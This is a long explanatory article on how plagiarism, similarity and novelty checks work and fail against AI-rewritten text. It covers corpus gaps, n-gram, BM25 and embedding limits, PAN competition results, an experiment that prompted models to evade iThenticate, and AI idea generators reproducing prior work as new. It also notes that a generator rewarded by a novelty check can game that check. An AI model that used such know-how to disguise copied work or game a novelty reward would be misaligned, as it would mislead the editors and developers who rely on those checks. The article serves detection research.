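# How generated content evades plagiarism, novelty and similarity checks

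## How a similarity check works and where a match can be lost

A similarity check compares a new item with a stored collection of older ones, called the reference corpus, and flags the item if any of them is similar enough. Universities run these checks on student essays, publishers on manuscripts, patent examiners on applications and programming teachers on homework. More recently, developers of AI systems that propose research ideas have used them to decide whether an idea is new. A clean result means only that one search of one reference corpus, using one measure of similarity, found no close match. It doesn't establish that the item is new, because the item may restate older content in different words.

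For a long time this weakness mattered less because disguising a text took work. Gienapp, Kircheis and colleagues (2021), in *A large dataset of scientific text reuse in Open-Access publications*, searched 4.2 million papers for reused passages but decided that looking for heavily reworded ones was not worth the computation. They reasoned that anyone who puts that much effort into hiding a copy loses the time that copying saves. That assumption no longer holds, because a generative language model can reword a page in seconds.

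Unlike similarity checks, classifiers that judge whether a text looks machine-written use only its wording and search no corpus. A classifier may flag a researcher's own findings if a chatbot polished them, but it will not flag a paragraph that a student copied by hand. Researchers now openly use AI to proofread and polish their writing, so Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, a report on a detection competition, that plagiarism checks cannot simply rely on AI classifiers. In *Academic Plagiarism Detection*, Foltýnek and colleagues (2019) describe an older method that also needs no corpus, called "intrinsic" detection, which looks for changes of writing style within a single document. Neither method can show that a text has a source or identify that source.

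### The parts of a check

The reference corpus sets the outer limit. Crossref, a membership organisation for scholarly publishers, offers its members a checking service that runs on iThenticate, a product of the company Turnitin. To join, a publisher registers links to the full texts of at least 90% of its journal articles, and Turnitin indexes them, so the corpus grows with the membership. It still has holes. A guide from the University of Reading warns staff that Turnitin's reports do not pick up matches to print books and journals, password-protected web pages, images or translated foreign-language works. (Translation is a slightly different problem from the others, since the original may well be in the corpus with no words in common with the copy.)

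Before indexing documents, software converts them to a standard form, a step called normalisation. The simplest version removes capitalisation, punctuation and formatting. Gienapp and colleagues also removed references, tables and numbers, because this standardised material had produced many false matches. For each feature of a text, the index lists the documents that have it, much as a book's index lists the pages where each term appears.

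Comparing a new document closely with everything in a large corpus would take far too long, so most checks begin with candidate retrieval, a fast, rough search that picks out a short list of possible sources. Recall, the share of true sources that the search finds, matters most at this stage. As Foltýnek and colleagues point out, the later analysis cannot identify a source that candidate retrieval has missed. When the search returns a ranked list, researchers usually report recall at k (R@k), the share of true sources that appear in the first k results.

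The comparison step then checks the new document against each candidate. It typically finds short matching stretches, called "seeds", extends each one to cover the whole passage around it, and filters out fragments too short to be meaningful. In Gienapp and colleagues' system, a seed was eight consecutive words that matched exactly. The system merged seeds no more than 250 characters apart into one passage, so two copied sentences with a new one between them counted as a single case.

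A similarity check reports a match when the similarity score passes a threshold. Gienapp and colleagues say that developers can't derive the right threshold formally and have to find it by experiment. Lowering it raises recall, the share of copied passages that the check finds, but also produces more false alarms, which are reported matches where nobody copied. The usual measure of how well a check avoids false alarms is precision, the share of reported matches that are real. Gienapp and colleagues tuned their comparison step on 10,000 pairs of documents with simulated plagiarism, giving priority to precision. They reached a precision of 0.93 at a recall of 0.46, so for every 100 copied passages the system found 46 and added roughly three or four false alarms. On human-written summaries of a source, recall fell to 0.1. Only a fifth of the test pairs contained no copying, so the same settings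 would give a lower precision on a set of mostly honest manuscripts.

The last step is review by a human reader. Turnitin tells its users that its percentage is a similarity score and not a plagiarism score, that there is no single acceptable value, and that a person must always review the matches, since correctly cited quotations and common phrases also raise the score. This review is needed because much reuse is legitimate. Gienapp and colleagues collected 91 million cases of reuse, and the vast majority were legitimate quotations, licence wording and standard statements of who contributed what. Human review can correct false alarms, but it cannot catch a source that the software missed, because the reader sees only the matches in the report.

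### N-grams, weighted words and embeddings

Similarity-checking software compares representations of texts because it cannot compare their meanings directly. The choice of representation largely determines which rewordings go undetected. Three types of representation are in common use.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, characters or code tokens. Broder gave the standard treatment in *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997), where he called n-grams "shingles". He compared two documents by dividing the number of distinct n-grams they share by the number of distinct n-grams that appear in either. The result, which he called resemblance and most people now call Jaccard similarity, runs from 0 to 1.

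The sentence "The model was trained on ten thousand labelled images of birds" has eleven words and therefore nine word trigrams. If "trained" is replaced with "fitted" and "labelled" with "annotated", six of the nine disappear, because each replaced word sits in three trigrams. "The model was", "on ten thousand" and "images of birds" remain. The two versions share three of fifteen distinct trigrams, so their Jaccard similarity falls from 1 to 0.2, although any reader would say the meaning has stayed the same.

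The score depends heavily on the length of the n-gram. The same pair of sentences scores 0.69 for single words, 0.43 for pairs of words, and 0 for runs of four words. Broder noted that short n-grams barely reflect changes in word order, while with long ones small edits lower the score too much, because changing one word alters n of them. He also defined containment, which divides the number of shared n-grams by the number in just one of the documents. If someone copies a 300-word abstract whole into a 6,000-word chapter, the resemblance is only about 0.05, but the containment of the abstract in the chapter is 1.

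To make this work on a very large corpus, Broder replaced the full sets with fingerprints, short numbers that a hash function computes from each n-gram, and kept only a small sample of them per document. If all possible n-grams are in a random order, the probability that two documents have the same lowest-ranking n-gram equals their resemblance. A sample can therefore hold the lowest-ranking fingerprint from each of many random orders, or the lowest hundred or so from one order, and the agreement between two samples estimates the resemblance without the original files. Broder and his colleagues used the method to group 30 million web pages, with a cut-off of 50% resemblance. Tools for comparing programs use fingerprints of code tokens in much the same way.

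BM25, the standard ranking formula of text search, discards word order and weighs individual words. A document's score is a sum over the words w of the query:

score = Σ idf(w) × tf / (k₁ × (1 − b + b × dl/avdl) + tf)

Here tf is the number of times w occurs in the document, dl is the document's length and avdl is the average document length in the corpus. The weight idf(w) is larger when fewer documents contain w. The constant k₁ is often set between 1.2 and 2, and b between 0.5 and 0.8. The fraction levels off as tf rises. With k₁ at 1.5 and a document of average length, one occurrence of a word gives 40% of the maximum, two give 57% and ten give 87%. A document therefore scores well if it shares many of the query's rarer words, and repeating one of them many times adds little.

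Nine of the eleven words in the bird sentence remain after the rewording, and "birds" probably has more weight than "trained" in a corpus of machine-learning papers. The rewording therefore affects BM25 less than it affects trigram matching. BM25 does especially well on technical writing, where highly specific terms often stay the same even under heavy paraphrase, as Greiner-Petter and colleagues noted in 2026. But a synonym adds nothing to the score, however close it is in meaning. BM25 also ignores word order, so "dogs bite men" gets the same score as "men bite dogs".

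Embeddings are meant to capture a text's meaning. A neural network trained to place texts of similar meaning close together converts each text into a list of numbers, usually several hundred to a few thousand. Cosine similarity treats two such lists as arrows in space and measures how nearly they point in the same direction. It multiplies the lists number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the lengths of both arrows. The result is 1 when the directions are identical. A good embedding model should place the two bird sentences close together, and this ability to match reworded text is the main appeal of the approach.

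Embeddings preserve topic best and are much less reliable on details that change or reverse a claim. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) used nine embedding models to compare the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that human judges had rated almost equivalent. The paraphrase scored between 0.82 and 0.95, the negation scored between 0.93 and 0.97, and no model scored the paraphrase higher. This example is worse than average, since the paraphrase scored higher than the negation about 77% of the time across all the pairs that people had rated as very similar. But length seems to make the problem worse. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two versions of a long sentence about grant funding that differ by two words have a cosine similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

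Embedding models also handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 models on retrieval that depended on a numerical detail, and their average accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that 19 of 24 models placed numbers closer together when they shared digits or fragments of text than when they were close in value. If a rewriter changed "ten thousand" to "ten million" in the bird sentence, the trigram score would drop, but the cosine similarity might barely change.

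Missing a negation is tolerable in a plagiarism check, since a sentence copied with a "not" inserted is still copied. It is more serious in a novelty check, because a paper that overturns an earlier result could look like a duplicate of it.

### Four places where a match is lost

Suppose the original bird sentence comes from a published paper and the reworded one appears in a new manuscript. The check can miss the match because the paper is not in the corpus, the search does not return it, the comparison step rejects it, or the score falls below the threshold. The report shows the same clean result in all four cases.

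Better software cannot find a match when the source is missing from the corpus. When the source is there, mature systems reliably find copied or moderately altered text and retrieve the original, according to *Improving Academic Plagiarism Detection for STEM Documents by Analyzing Mathematical Content* (2019).

Losses in the search are harder to notice. Gienapp and colleagues cut each paper into 50-word passages, computed ten hash values for each passage, and treated two papers as a candidate pair if any of their passages shared a value. They describe this as guaranteed to catch passages with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.1. But Broder's result suggests that the search would miss a pair of passages with a similarity of 0.1 about 35% of the time, because each of the ten independent hash values matches with a probability equal to the similarity. Papers that overlap in several places have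 several chances to match, so the loss for whole papers is smaller, but it is unlikely to be zero.

An embedding search has a limit of its own, which Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved. Take a corpus of n documents and a search that returns the best k. For every possible set of k documents to be the answer to some query, with a gap of 2γ between the scores of that set and the rest, the number of dimensions d in the embedding must satisfy

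d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The reason is geometric. Queries that return different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, and a space of d dimensions has room for only so many points at that spacing. With γ at 0.1 and a million documents, sets of ten need at least 52 dimensions and sets of a thousand need 3,296. These are minimums, and practice is worse. Weller and colleagues let an optimiser place the vectors freely, with no language to represent, and asked only for every pair of documents to be reachable. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that 1,024 dimensions would stop being enough at about four million documents.

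This limit matters mainly for texts that someone has assembled from several unrelated sources. The correct result is then an unusual set of documents, which may be impossible to return with any single query. The limit does not prove that an embedding search will miss any particular source, since a copied text usually resembles its source and a plagiarism check does not need every possible combination of results.

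If the search does return the paper, the comparison step can still discard it. The bird sentence contains four runs of eight words, and both "trained" and "labelled" fall inside all four. Replacing either word alone changes every run, so a check that needs an eight-word seed finds none and never computes a score.

A check built on trigrams would compute a similarity of 0.2, which a threshold of 0.5 would then suppress. Thresholds for embeddings are, if anything, harder to set, because the scale differs from model to model. For pairs of sentences that people judged nearly unrelated, Cao found that most models gave similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, while the models of one family, E5, gave 0.6 to 1. With a threshold of 0.9, the polar bear paraphrase would count as a match under the three E5 models in the comparison but not under the other six, while the negated sentence would count as a match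 under all nine. A threshold therefore needs to be retuned whenever the model changes.

Losses at each stage multiply. If a corpus held 90% of the relevant sources, the search returned 80% of those, and the comparison step and threshold together let through 70% of what the search returned, the check would find about half of the relevant sources. These figures are invented, but real checks are also limited by what the search returns. For plagiarism across languages, the 2019 study of STEM documents cites an experiment in which candidate retrieval reached a recall of at most 0.75, so even a flawless comparison step would have missed at least a quarter of the sources.

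### Degrees of pressure on the generator

How often these losses occur depends on how the text was produced, particularly on whether anything pushed the generator away from its source. Often nothing does, and a model asked for a research idea or a summary may restate existing work without the user or the developer having a check in mind. The check can then find any wording the model kept from the source.

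Telling the model to avoid detection, or just to reword thoroughly, removes some matches. In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) used several language models to paraphrase paragraphs from scientific papers. Almost every detection system they tested found fewer of the passages when the models were told to reword the text completely than when they were simply asked to paraphrase it. A recall figure should therefore be reported with the instruction given to the generator. Even with an instruction to evade detection or reword thoroughly, the model gets no feedback from the check on which changes made a difference.

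An optimised generator gets that feedback from the check's score. It is either a model that a developer has trained to score well on a check or a sampling process that keeps the outputs with the best scores. Either kind can find and exploit any regular blind spot in the check's corpus, representation or threshold, even if no one intends it to. For example, if a developer rewards a research system whenever a novelty search finds no match for its idea, an old idea in unfamiliar words earns the same reward as a new one.

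## Plagiarism checkers and rewritten text

When a journal editor runs a manuscript through iThenticate, the report gives the overall percentage of the text that matches anything in the corpus and lists the sources with a percentage for each. The individual percentages matter more than the overall one. iThenticate's *CrossCheck interpreting the similarity reports* gives the example of an overall score of 40%, which is probably fine if it consists of forty 1% matches but more concerning if it comes from a single match. Normal scores differ by subject and journal, and editors learn them from experience.

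*Using Crossref Similarity Check* (2018), Springer Nature's one-page guide for its editors, gives rough thresholds for similarity scores. For a manuscript of about 5,000 words, a score of 1% to 5% from one source is generally no sign of plagiarism. Editors should quickly screen a manuscript with a single-source score above 10% and carefully check one above 20%. The guide has no advice for scores between 5% and 10%. Five per cent of 5,000 words is 250 words, roughly one long paragraph. In February 2026 Turnitin added email alerts that tell editors when a manuscript exceeds a chosen overall or single-source score, according to its *iThenticate Product Updates*.

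A single-source score can be too low even for text copied word for word, because the summary report credits each passage to only one source. In an example from iThenticate's *CrossCheck plagiarism screening understanding the similarity score*, the summary shows a document matching source A by 20% and source B by 5%. A direct comparison with source B gives 15%, because another 10% of the document matches both sources and the summary credits it all to A. The effect should be largest on topics where many published papers resemble one another.

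Springer Nature also warned its editors that a low score does not rule out plagiarism and that iThenticate cannot find paraphrased text.

### Three rewritten health papers

Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, looked for signs that authors are exploiting this gap. They studied papers based on NHANES, a US government health and nutrition survey whose data anyone can download. Many of these papers test whether one exposure, such as a diet score, is associated with one outcome, such as kidney disease, which makes duplicates unusually easy to define. The team called papers redundant if they analysed the same exposure and outcome in the same national population.

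They began with 15,597 records from the medical database PubMed, covering January 2021 to July 2025, and removed comments and papers on a separate Korean survey. They then searched the titles for 217 exposures and 162 outcomes, which left 3,465 papers. After checking titles and abstracts, they identified 411 redundant papers covering 156 exposure-outcome pairs. Three pairs had six papers each, and one of these, on oxidative balance score and chronic kidney disease, reached six within a year. The yearly number of redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled.

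These numbers don't prove that anyone used AI. Maupin and colleagues matched the 411 papers by topic and did not compare their wording. Two teams with the same public data can choose the same question independently, and the first paper in each set duplicated nothing. Some increase is also normal when a field grows. If the number of papers doubles and authors choose topics at random, the number of coinciding pairs roughly quadruples. A 17-fold rise is much larger, so something else probably changed, but the search may have exaggerated the increase. The list of exposures came partly from the team's earlier work on questionable NHANES papers and partly from recent literature, so it was more likely to include topics that became fashionable recently.

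The timing does not settle the matter either. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (2026) found that publications based on NHANES and two other health data sources broke with their earlier trend in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. But papers using a US database of adverse drug events accelerated only in 2024, and two more sources had their larger jump in 2025. People may have discovered the datasets at different times. Maupin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell well-meaning newcomers from paper mills, which are companies that sell authorship of ready-made manuscripts. Yet they write that the only plausible explanation they see for the overall surge is that authors bought papers from the same suppliers. A count of matching topics cannot support a conclusion that strong, and a paper mill could produce duplicates with or without a language model.

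The second half of the study tested iThenticate. Three of the researchers each had a language model turn published papers on one heavily duplicated topic into a "new" manuscript, explicitly telling it to avoid plagiarism detection. They also altered the results and corrected errors by hand, and the work took about two hours per paper. In August 2025, iThenticate gave the three manuscripts overall similarity scores of 26%, 19% and 14%, excluding bibliographies. The highest single-source scores were 5%, 4% and 2%. Maupin and colleagues describe all three single-source scores as below the usual 5% warning level, although the first was exactly at it. All three were well below the 10% at which Springer Nature asks its editors to take a quick look.

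Three manuscripts are enough to show that this can happen, but they give little indication of how often. If only 37% of such rewrites got through, three out of three would still pass about one time in twenty, and these three were not a random sample. The study also has no comparison group. Ordinary NHANES papers describe the same survey and define the same variables, so they presumably overlap too, and without their scores it is hard to judge whether 26% is high or low for this kind of paper. If the single-source figures come from the summary report, they may also be too low, because five or six very similar papers existed on each topic. Maupin and colleagues don't suggest that their manuscripts would have passed an editor's reading or peer review.

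An earlier experiment had a quite different result. *The Ability of ChatGPT in Paraphrasing Texts and Reducing Plagiarism* (2024) tested 90 ChatGPT paraphrases of passages between one and seven paragraphs long, and their average similarity in iThenticate was still 45%. A second attempt lowered the average only from 48% to 42%, and the phrasing of the request made little difference. The Surrey team used newer models, worked on whole papers and edited the output, so it is unclear from the two studies which of these differences mattered most. The results do suggest that a plain request to an older chatbot left much of the original wording in place.

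### Matching paragraphs when the source is known

Outsiders can't see which step of iThenticate failed on the Surrey manuscripts. Two competitions at PAN, a workshop series on text forensics, are more informative because each isolated one step. In 2025 the organisers gave every system both the suspicious document and its source, so the systems could skip candidate retrieval and only had to mark the rewritten paragraphs and match them to the originals.

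Greiner-Petter and colleagues built the test from arXiv, an online archive of research papers. They paired each paper with a very similar one and, in most pairs, replaced some of the first paper's paragraphs with reworded paragraphs from the second. They used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Mistral 7B to reword the text. The dataset had 78,038 pairs, about a tenth of them reserved for the test. In three out of ten pairs, the first paper contained nothing from the second. In most of these, a model had reworded some of the first paper's own paragraphs, to identify systems that only recognise AI-written prose.

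A baseline from PAN's 2012 competition, which looks for runs of shared n-grams, had a recall of 0.05 and a precision of 0.54. These are macro averages, which count a short passage as much as a long one. The best embedding baseline used a model called Linq to pair each paragraph with the closest one in the source, and reported a match if their cosine similarity passed a threshold. Its recall was 0.83 and its precision 0.45. None of the four teams that entered did better overall. The rewording therefore hid about 95% of the copied passages from the n-gram baseline but only 17% from the Linq baseline.

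More than half of the embedding model's detections were false alarms. Two other embedding baselines did worse, marking honest paragraphs that a model had reworded more often than copied ones, and the baseline built on Llama marked them twice as often as copied ones. Greiner-Petter and colleagues think this happened because they chose each pair of papers for similarity, so almost any paragraph in one resembled something in the other. Real cases have the same difficulty, since plagiarists usually copy from papers on their own topic.

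The order reversed on PAN's older data from 2012. The word-overlap baseline had the best overall score, 0.50 against 0.39 for Linq, and its precision was 0.93 against 0.44. Linq still found more of the copied passages, with a recall of 0.42 against 0.24, but it reported each case about eight times on average. It worked on whole paragraphs, whereas the older plagiarism was often only a sentence or less, and Greiner-Petter and colleagues concede that this way of splitting the text did not suit the old data. The thresholds also came from the new data. These settings partly explain the reversal, but a university that replaced its word-overlap check with an embedding check could still get worse results on old-fashioned copying, so running both would be safer.

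The 2025 test was also artificial. Plagiarists don't normally start with someone's finished paper and swap in paragraphs from another, and the paragraphs of two scientific papers are rarely interchangeable. In *Overview of PAN 2026*, Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) admitted that the replaced paragraphs had been relatively easy to find using simple embedding similarity.

A newer method replaces similarity with prediction. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, compute the probability of the suspicious document P twice, once by itself and once with the candidate source S placed before it, and take the difference:

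D = log p(P | S) − log p(P)

If a passage P restates a source S, the model should assign P a higher probability when given S, even when the wording differs. A token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2 adds log 2, or about 0.69, to D. Since D is a sum over tokens, an examiner can see which tokens produce the gain. The method can also average only the tokens with the largest gains, so that pages of new writing do not hide a few copied passages. To check that the source caused the gain, Guo and colleagues replaced part of the relevant source material in 300 pairs with unrelated news text. The gain for copied passages grew steadily with the share of real source material that remained, while the gain for new passages stayed near zero.

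On 6,791 pairs derived from PAN 2025, the method had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.97. These figures are for whole pairs of documents, so they are not comparable with Linq's figures for passages. About 70% of the pairs contained copying, so a system that flagged every pair would have a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1. If the test portion had the same mix, the method wrongly flagged about a fifth of the pairs without copying. On pairs of news articles about the same event, however, a classifier built on the same measure flagged only 0.125%. These false-alarm rates differ so much that a journal would need to measure its own rate before relying on the method.

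### Finding merged sources among 100,000 papers

In 2026 the organisers withheld the sources. Each system received a generated paper and had to search a corpus of about 100,000 papers for the two to four real ones used to generate it. Guo and colleagues count 86,822 papers in the version they used. Greiner-Petter and colleagues generated the test papers with four models. These were GPT-OSS 120B, Qwen 3.5 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model merged two papers into one and could then merge the result with a third and a fourth. In a four-source paper, the first two sources were rewritten three times and the last one once. The final test had 200 generated papers, 122 of them with three sources.

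With the whole generated paper as its query, BM25 placed 57.7% of the true sources in its first ten results (R@10) and 78.2% in its first hundred (R@100). Linq, the best system of the year before, placed 44.5% and 72.6%. BM25 needs only individual words to match, and the rare words in scientific papers tend to survive rewording. The 2012 baseline, which also relies on word overlap, did badly in 2025 because it needs runs of consecutive words, which rewording breaks up.

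Technical terms survive rewording because they have no synonyms. A model can replace "shows" with "demonstrates", but renaming a particular algorithm or particle changes the claim. BM25 also gives these terms the most weight. In a common version of the formula, a word's weight is roughly the logarithm of the ratio between the corpus size and the number of documents containing the word. A term found in 20 of 100,000 papers then counts about twelve times as much as a word found in half of them. A full-length paper contains many such terms, so losing a few does little harm to the match. Numbers survive rewording too, since models tend to treat them as facts, but a baseline that matched only numbers had an R@10 of just 0.170. Most numbers are probably too common to identify a paper.

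The winning entry, from a team called JLP, had an R@10 of 0.854 and an R@100 of 0.963. It split the generated paper into sentences and used each one to query both a BM25 index of full papers and an embedding index of paragraph-sized pieces. It then combined the ranked lists by reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each paper by adding up 1/(k + rank) over the lists it appears in. With k set to 60, a common choice, a paper ranked first in three lists scores 3/61, or about 0.05, while one ranked twentieth in ten lists scores 10/80, or 0.125. A source that appears in many lists can therefore outrank a paper that matches only a few sentences very well.

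JLP also tried queries of up to ten sentences and of the whole document, but single sentences worked best. A sentence usually comes from one source, while a whole-document query mixes all the sources and the strongest one crowds out the others. The other teams' results fit this explanation. For many three-source papers, nearly all of those teams found the source that the model had added last and missed the two earlier ones. JLP's results showed no such pattern.

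JLP's result cannot be attributed to sentence queries alone, however, because JLP also built 200 practice papers from the corpus and used them to tune its settings, which other teams with similar systems had not done. A team that used BM25 alone, with paragraphs as queries, had an R@10 of 0.630. Another combined BM25 with embeddings and reached 0.648. When the second team used a separate model to reorder the candidates, R@10 fell to 0.565, so a comparison step can evidently discard sources that the search has already found. R@10 recovered to 0.671 only when the team blended the new scores with the old ones.

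Guo and colleagues had more success with reordering. They used their prediction measure to reorder 1,000 candidates per paper and scored 0.83 on nDCG@10, compared with 0.80 for JLP. nDCG@10 gives more credit for true sources near the top of the first ten. R@100, the share of true sources that appear in the first hundred, was 0.96 for both methods.

### How far the 2026 results carry over

The organisers selected the 200 papers partly for being traceable, which makes the R@100 of 0.963 less reassuring. They started with 1,000 sets of sources and got 898 usable papers. After a length filter, two language models rated the remaining papers on criteria that included how many searchable clues they kept and whether more than one source was visible. A third model used those ratings to choose 50 papers per generator. The selection also removed papers that were too easy, such as obvious patchworks,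 so it pushed the results in both directions. Only one of the 200 papers was too hard for every system. Its abstract was about digital health tools, while its sources covered video production and computer vision, so the model had apparently made the whole thing up.

Greiner-Petter and colleagues also made an unfiltered set of 543 papers. For each one, GPT-OSS received three sources at once and wrote the paper in one go. They could not run JLP's software on this set. The table compares five other systems on both sets. MRR, the mean reciprocal rank, averages 1 divided by the position of the first true source, so it is 1 if a true source always comes first.

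| System | R@10, filtered | R@10, unfiltered | MRR, filtered | MRR, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, whole paper | 0.577 | 0.550 | 0.832 | 0.570 |
| Linq embeddings | 0.445 | 0.533 | 0.699 | 0.558 |
| BM25, by paragraph | 0.630 | 0.775 | 0.935 | 0.774 |
| BM25 with E5 embeddings | 0.612 | 0.774 | 0.876 | 0.767 |
| BM25 with BGE-M3 embeddings | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.912 | 0.700 |

On the unfiltered set, R@10 rose for every team's system but fell slightly for plain BM25, and MRR fell for all of them, probably because the unfiltered papers vary more. In the filtered set, almost every paper had one source that was easy to find, the last one merged, and one or more that were hard. In the unfiltered set, many papers stayed close to all three sources and others to none. The E5 system's two scores, 0.774 and 0.767, are about what it would get if it ranked all three sources at the top for 77%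 of the papers and found none for the rest.

These results don't show that unfiltered plagiarism is easier to trace. The unfiltered papers all came from GPT-OSS, whose papers were also among the easier ones to trace in the filtered set, and no source was rewritten repeatedly. A miss is also not always a failure, because a model given three papers may ignore one, leaving nothing from it to find. Greiner-Petter and colleagues were unsure whether some of these papers contained enough source material to count as plagiarism, so they did not make this set the main test. They also had to correct the set's results after publication because it had contained invalid queries.

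The two competitions had conflicting results on whether better models leave fewer traces. In 2025, the paraphrases by the smallest model, Mistral, were the easiest to detect. In 2026, the papers by the two larger models, GPT-OSS and Qwen, were easier to trace than those by the two smaller models, which seem to have lost more of the source material. None of these models matches the best commercial models of late 2026, and the results give little basis for predicting how those would perform.

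Every source in the test was in the corpus, but in practice sources are often missing. The corpus came entirely from arXiv, and two thirds of the generated papers had sources in physics. Bevendorff and colleagues had planned to include medicine, the humanities and the social sciences, but the final test left them out. BM25 would probably do worse on a history essay, where more of the words can be replaced.

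The biggest limitation is that the test didn't require systems to decide whether a paper was plagiarised. The original plan included authentic papers for which the right answer was "no source", but all 200 papers in the final test were generated from real ones. PAN's *Generative Plagiarism Detection 2026* (2026) lists only ranking measures for the evaluation. A system that returns 100 candidates for a plagiarised paper will also return 100 for an honest one. At most four of the 100 can be right, so someone still has to reject at least 96. An editor who reads only the first ten would miss about one source in seven, even with the winning system.

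### Paraphrase detection in commercial products

Several companies now advertise paraphrase detection, but the term can mean either finding the source of reworded text or recognising AI-written text that someone has reworded with another tool. Turnitin uses it in the second sense. Its feature works only in English and does not look for the text's source, and Turnitin tells customers that the AI-writing percentage and the similarity score are completely independent. In August 2026 Turnitin stopped marking reworded AI text in a separate colour because the signals that distinguish it had become harder to interpret reliably. Its iThenticate release notes from August 2025 to November 2026 list AI-writing detection for more languages, detection of tools that disguise AI writing, and the email alerts, but no search for paraphrased sources. An editor with the latest version might therefore learn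 that a manuscript like the Surrey ones is probably AI-written, but not which papers it came from.

Other companies do search for the source. Copyleaks' *Plagiarism Detection Levels* describes separate settings for identical text, minor changes and paraphrased content. All three are on by default, but the configuration that Copyleaks recommends for fewer false alarms turns off paraphrase matching, the feature that might catch a rewritten paper. The documentation gives no accuracy figures. Its example of a paraphrase keeps several words of the original, including "brown fox", so it doesn't show how the product handles thorough rewriting.

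ScanMyEssay's *Can Viper detect paraphrased content?* (2025) tells users of the Viper checker that no plagiarism checker can detect every paraphrase and that heavily rewritten passages may not appear in the results. Packback, which makes software for class discussions and assignments, compares a student's writing with other students' posts and submissions. Its *Paraphrase Detection in the Uniqueness Score* asks instructors to treat a paraphrase match as context rather than a conclusion.

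There seem to be no published independent tests of these newer features on text rewritten by current models. Among older tests, *Testing of support tools for plagiarism detection* (2020) evaluated 15 web-based systems and found that some helped, but the systems missed part of the plagiarism and sometimes flagged original text. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) report that Turnitin did not identify the original paper behind any of the copied research proposals they gave it.

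*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) includes a test of two plagiarism checkers, Turnitin and PlagScan, on text reworded by older programs that mostly swap words for synonyms. Turnitin's average match for reworded documents ranged from 31% to 74%, depending on the program, and PlagScan's was much lower. Both systems found long passages more reliably than short ones. The researchers concluded that if someone copies a few paragraphs and rewords them this way, the overlap often stays below the software's reporting threshold. In unaltered text submitted for comparison, Turnitin matched 98.7% of the Wikipedia text and 84% of the arXiv text, but only 5.4% of the text from student theses, most of which was presumably missing from its corpus.

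## Novelty checks on research ideas

Someone can copy a research paper's idea without reusing any of its sentences, which leaves little for text-matching tools to detect. Systems that generate research ideas with language models therefore need a different kind of check, but many never consult the literature. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, surveyed such systems and found that more of them rely on the model's internal knowledge, or rank the generated ideas against each other, than search for earlier papers.

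Systems that search the literature mostly work the same way. A language model writes queries for the idea, a literature service such as Semantic Scholar returns papers, and a model compares each paper with the idea. If one is too similar, the system discards the idea. The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for writing whole papers, uses this kind of check. Outside evaluators found that it had accepted micro-batching, a well-established technique, as original.

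In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto built a pipeline with such a check for a study in which researchers rated its ideas as more novel than those of human experts. They instructed the model not to copy or build on the papers it had retrieved. The pipeline generated about 4,000 ideas on a topic, and about 200 remained after it removed near-repeats. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi report that the literature check discarded only about 1% of the proposals. A rate that low would be appropriate if nearly all of the proposals were new.

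### Experts told to look for copying

Gupta and Pruthi recruited 13 experts, told them to presume that each document they reviewed had copied something, and asked them to find the source. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals they generated with the 2024 pipeline and 14 examples from earlier papers on AI-generated research. Twelve experts each received five of the new proposals and assessed the three closest to their field, often spending more than an hour on one. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely novel) to 5 (its method matched an existing paper step by step). A score of 4 meant that the document had borrowed heavily from a few papers.

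Gupta and Pruthi then asked the source papers' authors whether they agreed. The authors confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Including unconfirmed cases, 18 documents (36%) scored 4 or 5. Only two scored 1.

One of the copied proposals described a way to estimate how much to trust a language model's answer. The method samples several answers to the same question, measures how similar they are, and builds what the proposal called a "resonance graph" from the similarities. An earlier paper had done the same thing under the standard name, a weighted adjacency matrix, which is a table of how strongly each pair of points in a graph is connected. A search for "resonance graph" is unlikely to return that paper, though a reader who has both documents can see that the steps correspond.

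Nothing suggests that anyone was trying to get such proposals past the check. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) calls this situation "automated plagiarism" and argues that the missing attribution results from how models generate text, not from the researcher's intent.

The 24% is a rough figure. Twelve cases in 50 give a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 37% if the sample is random, and this one was not. Forty of the 50 documents came from one system. According to the peer-review record of *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta had also assessed ten of the published examples himself during exploratory work and scored six of them 4 or higher. Those ten are among the 50, and their scores were adjusted after the source authors replied. If all six cases stood, the other 40 documents contained six confirmed cases, or 15%.

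The source authors were more cautious than the experts, lowering the score by one point in a third of cases and by two or more in another 22%. One reviewer had worried that they might be biased because they were confirming suspicions about copies of their own work. Their caution makes the confirmed cases more credible, but it also means that a single expert's score was often too high. Gupta and Pruthi regard 24% as a lower bound because more experts per document might have found more sources, but more experts might also have rejected some of the matches.

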